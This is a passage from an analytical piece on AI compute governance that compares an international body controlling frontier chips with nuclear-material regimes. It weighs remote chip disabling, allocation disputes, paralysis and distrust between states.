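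Critics are right that an AI model can spread in ways that plutonium cannot, but the case for chip controls is about how models are produced. Belfield says this case would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if companies could not get enough electricity to one place, or if algorithms or distributed training improved a great deal. Electricity has not been the obstacle so far, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Better algorithms and distributed training are more likely to weaken the case.

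### Effects on abuse, paralysis and distrust

A body that controlled compute would have more scope to abuse its position than one that controlled uranium. If it could disable chips remotely, it could stop a data centre from using them almost at once. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. The IAEA has no comparable control over nuclear power stations. Because civilians also depend on compute, a cut-off would harm hospitals and banks as well as any dangerous project.

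Officials can also tell whether an order for uranium is reasonable, because each refuelling of a reactor takes a known amount, but nobody can say how many chips a country such as Brazil needs. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, and that AI has no obvious equivalent point. Governments would always have a reason to ask for more compute, and the board would have more to argue about and more room to favour friendly governments.

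An international body that controlled frontier compute would also be more prone to paralysis than one that controlled nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute rules at least once a year because the technology changes so fast, while the Seabed Authority has yet to finish its rules for commercial mining. Delays in allocating compute would also do more harm than delays in allocating uranium. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, a country that receives its chips a year late gets only 40 percent of the share it would have had.

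Distrust is more likely because it is hard to see inside a data centre and easy to copy a model. Chip-making is concentrated, which would make new chips easier to count and should reassure members that nobody is cheating. But the most important firms are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so China would have good reason to suspect that their governments controlled the body.

Rapid growth in the world's computing power may make it somewhat easier to trust a host country not to seize the facilities on its soil. Seized plutonium keeps its value, but a government that seized a data centre would see its share of the world's computing power halve every nine months unless it could get replacement chips, and the few companies that make them could refuse to sell. This reason for trust would not apply if the site held a finished model that the host's troops could copy on the first day.
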